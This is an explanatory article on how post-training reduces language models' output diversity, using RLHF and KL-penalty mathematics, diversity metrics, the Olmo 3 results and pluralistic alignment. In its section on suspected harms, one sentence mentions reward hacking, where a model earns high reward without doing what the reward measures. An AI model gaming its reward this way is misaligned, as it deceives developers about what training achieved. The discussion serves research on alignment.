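# Why output diversity matters for alignment beyond benchmark accuracy

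## What is output diversity, and why does alignment training reduce it?

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers to the same prompt vary across repeated samples. The answers may differ in wording (the same advice, phrased another way), meaning (different advice) or stance (one answer for a policy, another against it), and a model can lose one kind of diversity while keeping another. Diversity usually falls when developers turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant. Researchers call a large drop diversity collapse. Diversity matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because several things alignment researchers want from a model depend on the whole range of answers it can give. Most benchmarks don't measure that range because they grade only one answer per question.

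### From text predictor to assistant

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers, and sampling means drawing answers from that distribution.

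Temperature is the usual control over randomness. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and higher values flatten it. As t approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For an output distribution $\pi$ over answers $y$, the formula is

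$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y).$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. A model that splits its answers 55 to 45 between two options has an entropy of 0.99 bits, just under the two-option maximum of 1 bit. A 99 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many people wrote that text, so a base model's answers vary a good deal. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example answers to imitate. In preference optimisation, they train it towards the answers that people (or other models) rated higher in side-by-side comparisons. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards uses tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training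 makes the successful ones more likely.

The Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy from every training stage, illustrate how much data training uses. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in its main training run. Its reasoning version was then trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, and trained further on about 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards.

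### What a benchmark score leaves out

On a question with two possible answers, suppose Model A gives the right answer 55% of the time and Model B gives it 99% of the time. Greedy decoding picks the more probable answer, so both models get full marks. If they favoured the wrong answer by the same amounts, both would score zero. The score depends only on which answer is more probable, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap.

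Some benchmarks sample instead, and report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That figure does separate 55% from 99%, though it registers the change purely as improvement. A fuller measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one problem on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability P,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-P)^k.$$

Two models with the same average pass@1 on a set of problems can differ in pass@k. Suppose Model A has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems, while Model B always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, Model A's pass@10 is 99.9%, while Model B's is still 50%. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts.

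Even pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions and a checker that identifies which solution the model found. One task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. They measure diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions, or $1-\sum_c q_c^2$, where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution c. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. A model that found a new colouring every time would have the same accuracy.

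### The objective behind preference training

The classic form of preference optimisation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a numerical score r(y), so that differences in score predict the comparisons. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If a fraction p of raters prefers y to y′, it sets

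$$p = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

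The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective when the model gives answers more probability than the reference model did, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Some papers, including the survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use β for the inverse, so a large β there means a weak penalty.) The penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting away from natural language, forgetting earlier skills, or exploiting errors in the reward model (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*).

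The best possible solution has a simple form. Writing the two terms under one average and rearranging gives

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the maximum lies at $\pi=\pi^*$. In words, the ideal model takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

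### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this optimum does when raters disagree. With two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that $e^{r(y)}/e^{r(y')}$ equals p/(1 − p), the ratio of the two camps. Substituting that into the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

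Training thus raises the preference shares to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives every answer equally often and β = 1, the trained model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues put the β values used in practice between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β = 0.1. If raters split 80–20, the ratio is 4. Raising it to the power 1/β = 10 gives about a million, so the majority's answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. If they split 55–45, the ratio is 11/9, which becomes about 7.4, and the majority's answer gets 88%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

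| Raters' split | Majority answer's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

More options make things worse for a leading answer's rivals. Slocum and colleagues use the example of a question about reducing income inequality, on which 55% of people choose one policy and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three others. What counts now is the leader's margin over each rival. At β = 0.1, 55 against 20 becomes roughly 25,000 to 1, and the leading policy takes more than 99.99% of the probability. (This version of the result needs a further assumption, that a single score per answer can reproduce everyone's rankings.)

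The reference model can weaken the effect or reverse it. If it gave the minority answer ten times the probability of the majority answer, the majority answer would end at 43% in the 55–45 case at β = 0.1. The same reference model would barely change the result in the 80–20 case.

Slocum and colleagues also apply the argument to choices nobody cares about, such as which of two synonyms to use, and say that the optimal model would pick one word nearly every time. The formula only partly supports this. An even split stays even at any β, and at β = 0.1 a 52–48 split becomes 69–31, which is a noticeable shift but not a collapse. For the model to pick one word nearly every time from a 52–48 split, β would have to be close to 0.01.

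All of this describes an optimum, and real training stops short of it. The value of p also reflects two sources of disagreement, which the formula treats alike. Raters hold different values, but some are also careless or guessing. When disagreement comes from carelessness or guessing, amplifying the majority removes error, as taking a vote does. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they trained on, and researchers attribute much of that to random noise. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the raters' votes to a single majority label before training, so a 55–45 split looks the same as unanimity in the data.

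### Separate weights for variety and for closeness

The remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose starts from an identity. A KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)-H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The first part is the model's own entropy, so the penalty already contains a bonus for varied answers. The second, the cross-entropy, is low when the model's answers are ones the reference model finds likely. The usual objective multiplies both by the same β. A developer who lowers β to let the reward have more influence therefore shrinks the bonus for variety by the same factor, probably without meaning to. Soft Preference Learning gives each part its own weight and maximises

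$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the two-answer case, the optimum is now proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting α equal to β is the same as ordinary RLHF. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the raters' 55–45 split becomes 73–27 instead of 88–12. At α = 1, the model matches the raters' split exactly. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would do the same, but it would hold the model much closer to its reference on everything else.

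But raising α also lowers the exponent β/α on the reference model, which makes unlikely text of every sort more probable, including bad text. In their experiments, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values of α between the ordinary setting and full proportionality.

Since the new optimum is the old one raised to the power β/α and rescaled, α/β behaves like a temperature applied to whole answers. Ordinary sampling temperature instead rescales the probabilities at each token, which can change which answers are likelier than others. For example, suppose a model opens with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, ten good continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, a good continuation has a probability of 90% and a garbled one 10%, so the garbled answer has a probability of 4%. A token-level temperature of 2 raises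 the garbled answer to 11% and lowers each of the ten good ones to 5.5%. The same temperature on whole answers gives 6% for the garbled answer and 7.5% for each of the ten, so the garbled answer remains less likely than any of them. An answer of several hundred tokens has several hundred chances for this kind of error, and ordinary sampling does degrade quickly at temperatures above 1.

### When the target itself has one peak

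Disagreement among raters is only one way for the optimum to be narrow. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, took the same optimum and asked, for any reward at all, how it divides probability between two answers. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

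If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Even perfect training, with unlimited data and computing power, would produce a distribution with a single peak, because that distribution maximises the training objective.

When the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, for any β. An answer that was fifteen times more likely than another before training remains fifteen times more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse too, since lopsided reference models are common and training does nothing to correct them. That seems to stretch the word, because the optimum preserves a concentration that was already there.

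Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards normally rewards all correct answers equally, giving each a score of 1 and every wrong answer 0. In theory, a KL penalty therefore protects variety. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimal model approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. If a base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%, the optimal model in this limit gives the correct answers 20%, 44% and 36%.

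Dymetman expects different results in practice, because a real network can rarely match that ideal exactly and training selects among imperfect approximations. At small β, this selection depends on accuracy. In a toy example, a distribution that is right 98% of the time and puts 88% of its probability on one answer beats one that is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the ideal proportions.

### Narrowing without a KL penalty

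Many developers now omit the penalty from this kind of training. Dymetman cites their argument that it is needlessly conservative when a model has to learn long chains of reasoning. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes its removal as one of the changes that define DAPO, a method built on the widely used GRPO. The reinforcement learning stage for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 also omitted the penalty.

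The only remaining term is the average reward, which neither favors nor penalizes variety among correct answers. A model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its attempts over every correct answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already pointed out that, without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer or answers.

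The push towards one answer comes from the way training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised learner that chooses directly among a list of outcomes and improves by small continuous steps. For any two outcomes i and j, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. The probability multiplies the update because the model learns from its own samples, and it samples likely answers more often.

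Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a single wrong answer has the other 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but their updates are 0.15 and 0.10 because each update is the advantage multiplied by the answer's probability. The more likely answer's lead therefore grows, even though the two are equally good, and its higher probability then leads to a larger update. Solving the equation for this case gives them probabilities of about 82% and 17% when accuracy reaches 99%. After that, the advantages are close to zero and the gap widens more and more slowly. Sinha and colleagues call complete collapse inevitable. This is true of the example in the limit, but a training run of ordinary length might end well before then.

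They also describe the collapse as independent of any entropy regularisation, which is hard to accept as stated. Adding an entropy term or a KL penalty changes the objective, and the optimum for the penalised version keeps correct answers in the reference model's proportions. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim more modestly that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning.

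Real training samples a limited number of attempts, which makes the feedback harder to undo. d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that as a solution becomes rare, it stops appearing among the sampled attempts and so cannot earn a reward. With 16 attempts per problem, a solution at 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing in a given round. They also found narrower sets of correct solutions after training in 14 of 15 comparisons on one small model.

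Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward, so this mathematics doesn't cover it, but it can still reduce a model's diversity if the example answers resemble one another. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had already lost most of its variety in meaning by the end of this stage, and they suspect this happened because just two models wrote all the examples. Alignment training therefore reduces diversity through several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not affect another.

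### The suspected harms and the case against them

A narrowed model may present the majority's view as the only one, failing to represent people who reasonably disagree. It may give the same answer so consistently that agreement among its repeated answers no longer shows how likely it is to be right. It may keep trying one method on a hard problem and miss solutions that a more varied model would have found. Less varied behaviour during training may affect whether developers discover reward hacks, which earn a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. When a model's outputs become training data for its successors, each round may narrow them further. The opposing view is that a sharper distribution reflects justified confidence, because a model that has learned which answers are better should give them more often, and people can rely on it more when it does.

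## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly half the time, splits its correct answers evenly between two methods, and never makes the same mistake twice. Two of its answers, drawn at random, differ 87.5% of the time. If training makes the model correct every time and it still uses both methods equally, two answers differ 50% of the time. The diversity score has fallen by more than 40%, yet the model has kept both correct methods. If more training makes it abandon one of them, the score falls to zero, and the model has lost a method that might have been useful. The raw score alone can't distinguish losing mistakes from losing a correct method.

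### How researchers score variety

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of loss in Olmo 3. They took 13 versions of the model, each with 7 billion parameters, and drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. The tasks included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and PRISM, a set of prompts that touch on values and contested topics. They scored each set of answers in four ways.

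The wording score counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all 16 answers, with a correction for length. The meaning score uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. It is the average distance between pairs of answers:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),$$

where K is the number of answers and $e_i$ is the embedding of answer i. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings to estimate how many distinct kinds of answer the set contains. If 16 answers fall into two unrelated groups of eight, D is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. For the contradiction score, a classifier judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, 1 means that they are neutral on balance, and anything above 1 means that contradictions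 outweigh implications.

A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. On the story task, Olmo 3's reasoning version scored 0.80 for variety in wording and 0.20 for variety in meaning, while the base model scored 0.23 and 0.54. "The city should build more homes" and "new housing ought to go up in town" share almost no word sequences, so a model that keeps rephrasing one idea gets a high wording score and a low meaning score. Repetition within single answers probably widens the gap between the models' wording scores, because the wording score pools all the answers before counting, and base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. At the base model's recommended temperature of 1, its wording score on stories was 0.36.

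The meaning score is the more useful of the two for this question, though it has limits. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared automatic measures with an AI judge's ratings on a five-level scale. Measures based on word sequences had nearly reached their maximum by level 2 or 3, while embedding distance kept rising through all five. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested a new measure on sets of texts with human diversity labels, and an older one based on sentence embeddings still did better. But there is no standard embedding measure. *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool, implements 22 of them, and its developers note that the choice of embedding model determines which aspect of the text is compared. Human ratings also have limits, since they are expensive and the quality of the writing can influence them, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026).

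### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3 has three lines of post-trained models: Think, the reasoning version; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero. Think and Instruct went through all three stages of post-training, while RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how the meaning score changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

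| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to data. Two models wrote Think's fine-tuning examples, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data, however, because the developers built Instruct by fine-tuning Think again after Think's supervised stage. This second round of fine-tuning started from a model with 38% of the base model's diversity and raised it to 62%. Broader data may well have caused the recovery, but retraining a collapsed model on almost any new data might also have restored some variety.

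RL-Zero's 93% came with lower quality. Its variants solved 50–61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, close to the base model's 56%, while Instruct solved 80% and Think 93%. An AI judge also rated RL-Zero's stories about as good as the base model's. These models may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little.

On PRISM, the meaning score fell by 78% in both Think and Instruct, from 0.41 to 0.09, which was among the steepest drops, while RL-Zero kept 95% on average. Two texts on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if they take opposite sides, so this doesn't show that 78% of the viewpoints disappeared. The contradiction score fell much less, from 1.09 for the base model to 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct, but Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether Think's remaining contradictions are different stances or incoherence.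 The classifier behind that score was built for single sentences, so they matched sentences by their position in each answer, which is a crude way to compare two long texts.

### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

For the six tasks whose answers software can check, Karouzos and colleagues computed the meaning score over all answers and again over only the correct ones. If the score also drops among correct answers, removing errors can't fully explain the drop. They call the part of the drop that remains when only correct answers are counted "genuine narrowing".

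The table shows the calculation for Instruct on four tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and MBPP and HumanEval are sets of Python programming problems. The "implied" column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers, based on the average scores Karouzos and colleagues report. The last column gives the share they state in their text.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Genuine narrowing, implied | Genuine narrowing, stated |
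|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% (all mathematics) |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two columns roughly agree except on MBPP. The stated figure there may be the share due to removed errors, mislabeled, since 38 and 62 add up to 100. (Think's averages imply 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP.) A separate measure, which compares the structure of correct programs, also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP, where it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval it barely changed for Instruct.

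The split is only approximate, because the score for correct answers covers only prompts on which a model succeeded at least twice, and a base model succeeds on fewer and probably easier prompts than its successors. Even so, the IFEval result seems hard to explain as error removal, because the base model's correct answers there were almost as varied as its answers overall, and most of that variety disappeared.

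Another experiment shows that a recovery in raw diversity can be misleading. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and reported that this restored no diversity on any task. That holds for PRISM, where the meaning score rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. But on a task of summarising Reddit posts, their own figures show that the score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Quality also fell sharply. An AI judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning but only 13% without it, so much of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

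### Counting only usable answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case that post-training doesn't reduce useful variety, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts, which described a program's input but left its purpose to the model, and drew 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on every test. Their score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of programs drawn.

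Preference-tuned models beat both base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning on this score because more of their programs ran. They came last on a measure that used embeddings of the code and ignored validity. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the models with only supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose a fine-tuned model writes 16 valid programs out of 32, of which 14 are distinct, and a preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs, of which 18 are distinct. The preference-tuned model wins by 18 to 14. Yet 88% of the fine-tuned model's valid programs are distinct, against 64% of the preference-tuned model's. (The number of valid programs itself affects these percentages, so Shypula and colleagues compared pairs of programs instead.)

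An AI judge rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings, multiplied by one minus the similarity. The results for Tulu 3, an openly released series of post-trained Llama 3.1 models, show how much the weighting matters. The scores are out of 100 and are for the 8-billion-parameter versions with a plain prompt.

| Version | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Quality-weighted diversity |
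|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 60 | 20 |
| After preference and reinforcement training | 91 | 25 | 19 |

Between the last two rows, the model's unweighted diversity fell by 58%, but the weighted score hardly changed. The formula multiplies by quality twice, so the rise in quality from 59 to 91 increases the score by a factor of about 2.4, enough to offset the loss of diversity.

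Shypula and colleagues' raw scores don't clearly support the large advantage they report for preference-tuned models over fine-tuned ones in story writing. At 70 billion parameters with a plain prompt, the fine-tuned Tulu 3 scored 23 and the fully trained one scored 16. With other prompts, the fully trained model was slightly ahead. Preference-tuned models beat base models more consistently, although Meta's own Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 scored below their base models with every prompt tested.

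Which measure to use depends on the purpose. For someone who draws 32 stories and throws away the bad ones, the number of distinct good stories left is what matters, and Shypula and colleagues measure something close to that. Finding out whether a model has stopped giving certain good answers requires comparing good answers with good answers, and that comparison shows that preference training does narrow the range. On contested questions, no test can mark a political opinion as correct, so a judge has to decide which answers are good enough to count. A judge that favours mainstream views would record the loss of a minority view as an improvement in quality. A count of separate answers can also overstate the loss if one answer now combines information that the base model spread over several, as Lake, Choi and Durrett argued in 2025.

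### Comparing a model with the people it imitates

None of these scores says how much variety a model ought to have. In some tasks, people supply a reference point. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match. For a distribution p over answers, the chance of a match is $C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$, and their collision ratio is

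$$R=\frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}.$$

If people split 50–50 on a question, two people picked at random agree half the time. If a model splits 90–10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so R, the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate, is 1.64. R is above 1 when the model's answers are less varied than those of the people it is meant to imitate, and below 1 when they are more varied.

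Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models, already trained to follow instructions, on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt asked the model to answer as a member of a demographic group. Three of the models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth began near 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real survey answers. Once they used more than about 3,000 answers, every median ratio was within 10% of 1. Smaller datasets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the ratio for the model that had started near 1 rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

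On programming problems, two models wrote programs that were more alike than human solutions, and the other two wrote programs that were more varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level of variety. Some of the extra variety may have come from incorrect programs, because the human solutions had passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid.

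There is a mathematical reason to expect this convergence. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that closely imitates varied data can't be much less varied than the data. The theorem doesn't guarantee variety after preference training, because the distribution that such training aims for can itself be narrow. A ratio of 1 also doesn't show which answers the model gives. If people split 90–10 and the model splits 10–90, the ratio is exactly 1.

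### Data, training method and model size

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the role of data more cleanly than the Olmo comparison does. They fine-tuned models on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics.

The training method matters too. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training the same small model on the same 1,500 mathematics problems. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. The other was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model attempts each problem eight times and learns to imitate its shortest correct attempt. GRPO reduced the number of different final answers per problem by 1.3 on average, while rejection sampling increased it by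 about 0.6.

Most of that gap reflected differences in accuracy. GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy from about 59% to 63%, which left fewer wrong answers to count, while rejection sampling lowered it to 57%. Among correct solutions, Rath and colleagues still found 15% less variety after GRPO, and 14% less when they compared solutions of equal length. They measured variety by counting three-word sequences, so the solutions differed in wording but may not have differed in method. The experiment covered only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

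Springer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and an AI judge labelled features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Variety rose with size among base models but fell with size among post-trained models, even though larger models know more and might be expected to keep more of their variety. Asking for several different stories at once increased variety, but the post-trained models' stories were still less varied than the base models'.

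They attribute this to large models fitting the fine-tuning data more closely, including its narrow range of subjects. In their own training runs, models that fitted the data better wrote less varied stories, and so did models that had seen more examples. The result again depends on how diversity is measured. Shypula and colleagues found that larger models had more quality-weighted diversity than smaller ones.

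Springer and colleagues also tested whether a model has to lose this variety to become a useful assistant. They trained a base model on documents with added tags for features such as topic and location. During fine-tuning, they gave the model tags for each example but almost never trained it to predict them, so its choice of subject stayed close to what it had learned from the original documents. The resulting model picks tags first, then writes a story to match. At 2.5 billion parameters, this method recovered about 85% of the story variety that ordinary fine-tuning had removed. The stories were more varied than the ordinary model's at similar judged quality, and average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 62.3%, against 62.4% for the ordinary model. Collapse therefore depends on the data as well as the method, and at least some of it is real narrowing that better training could have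 avoided.

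## Does a narrowed model still represent people who disagree?

Olmo 3's answers to PRISM's contested prompts became much more alike during post-training, but the diversity scores don't measure whether whole viewpoints disappeared. Answering that question requires defining what it means for a model to represent people who reasonably disagree. Researchers call this ability pluralism, and a model can have one kind without another.

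### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed definitions that many later studies have adopted. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of Canadians hold an opinion, a model that matches Canadians expresses it in 30% of its samples.

Overton pluralism means setting out every reasonable answer in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or that an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept.

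A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully adopts a perspective, such as that of a political party or a school of philosophy, when prompted to.

Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to ban private cars from the centre and 40% don't. The table shows three ways a model might answer when asked whether the city should ban them.

| Model's behaviour | Distributional | Overton | Steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
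| Argues for the ban in 60% of samples and against it in 40%, whatever side the user asks for | Yes | No | No |
| Always sets out both cases, whatever side the user asks for | No | Yes | No |
| Argues for the ban unless the user asks for the case against | No | No | Yes |

A resident who asks the distributional model the question once gets only one side. The Overton model gives everyone both sides, but it would score zero for diversity of stance because its stance is the same in every sample. A fall in the diversity of sampled stances is therefore direct evidence only about distributional pluralism.

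### Early comparisons with opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran the first large study of this kind, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

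Survey options often run in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The researchers therefore used a distance W that counts how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N options, the score is

$$A = 1-\frac{W}{N-1}.$$

If everyone picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67 and a model that always picks the fourth scores 0.

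All 60 groups matched the general public better than any of the models. OpenAI's preference-trained models did worse than its base models. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, and its choices approximated the most common views of liberals and moderates. Its answers implied an approval rating of over 99% for Joe Biden. Yet it matched liberals less well than the base model davinci (0.72 against 0.77), because it left out liberals who disagree with most other liberals. For very conservative people, the scores were 0.66 and 0.77 respectively.

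A model can score well on this measure just by spreading its answers across the options. If people split 40–30–20–10 over four ordered options, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. The small base model ada had some of the best scores in the study, but when Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer as members of particular groups, the other models generally improved and ada did not. Some of the base models' advantage may have come from answering almost at random.

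That steering test covered 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models moved modestly closer to the group named in the prompt, but they still represented some groups better than others.

Sorensen and colleagues ran a cleaner before-and-after comparison on survey questions from several countries. They compared models' answers with people's using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.53 after post-training. For Gemma, the distance from Japanese respondents' answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The only exception to this increase was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and they doubted whether the two GPT-3 models they compared were really a base model and its post-trained version.

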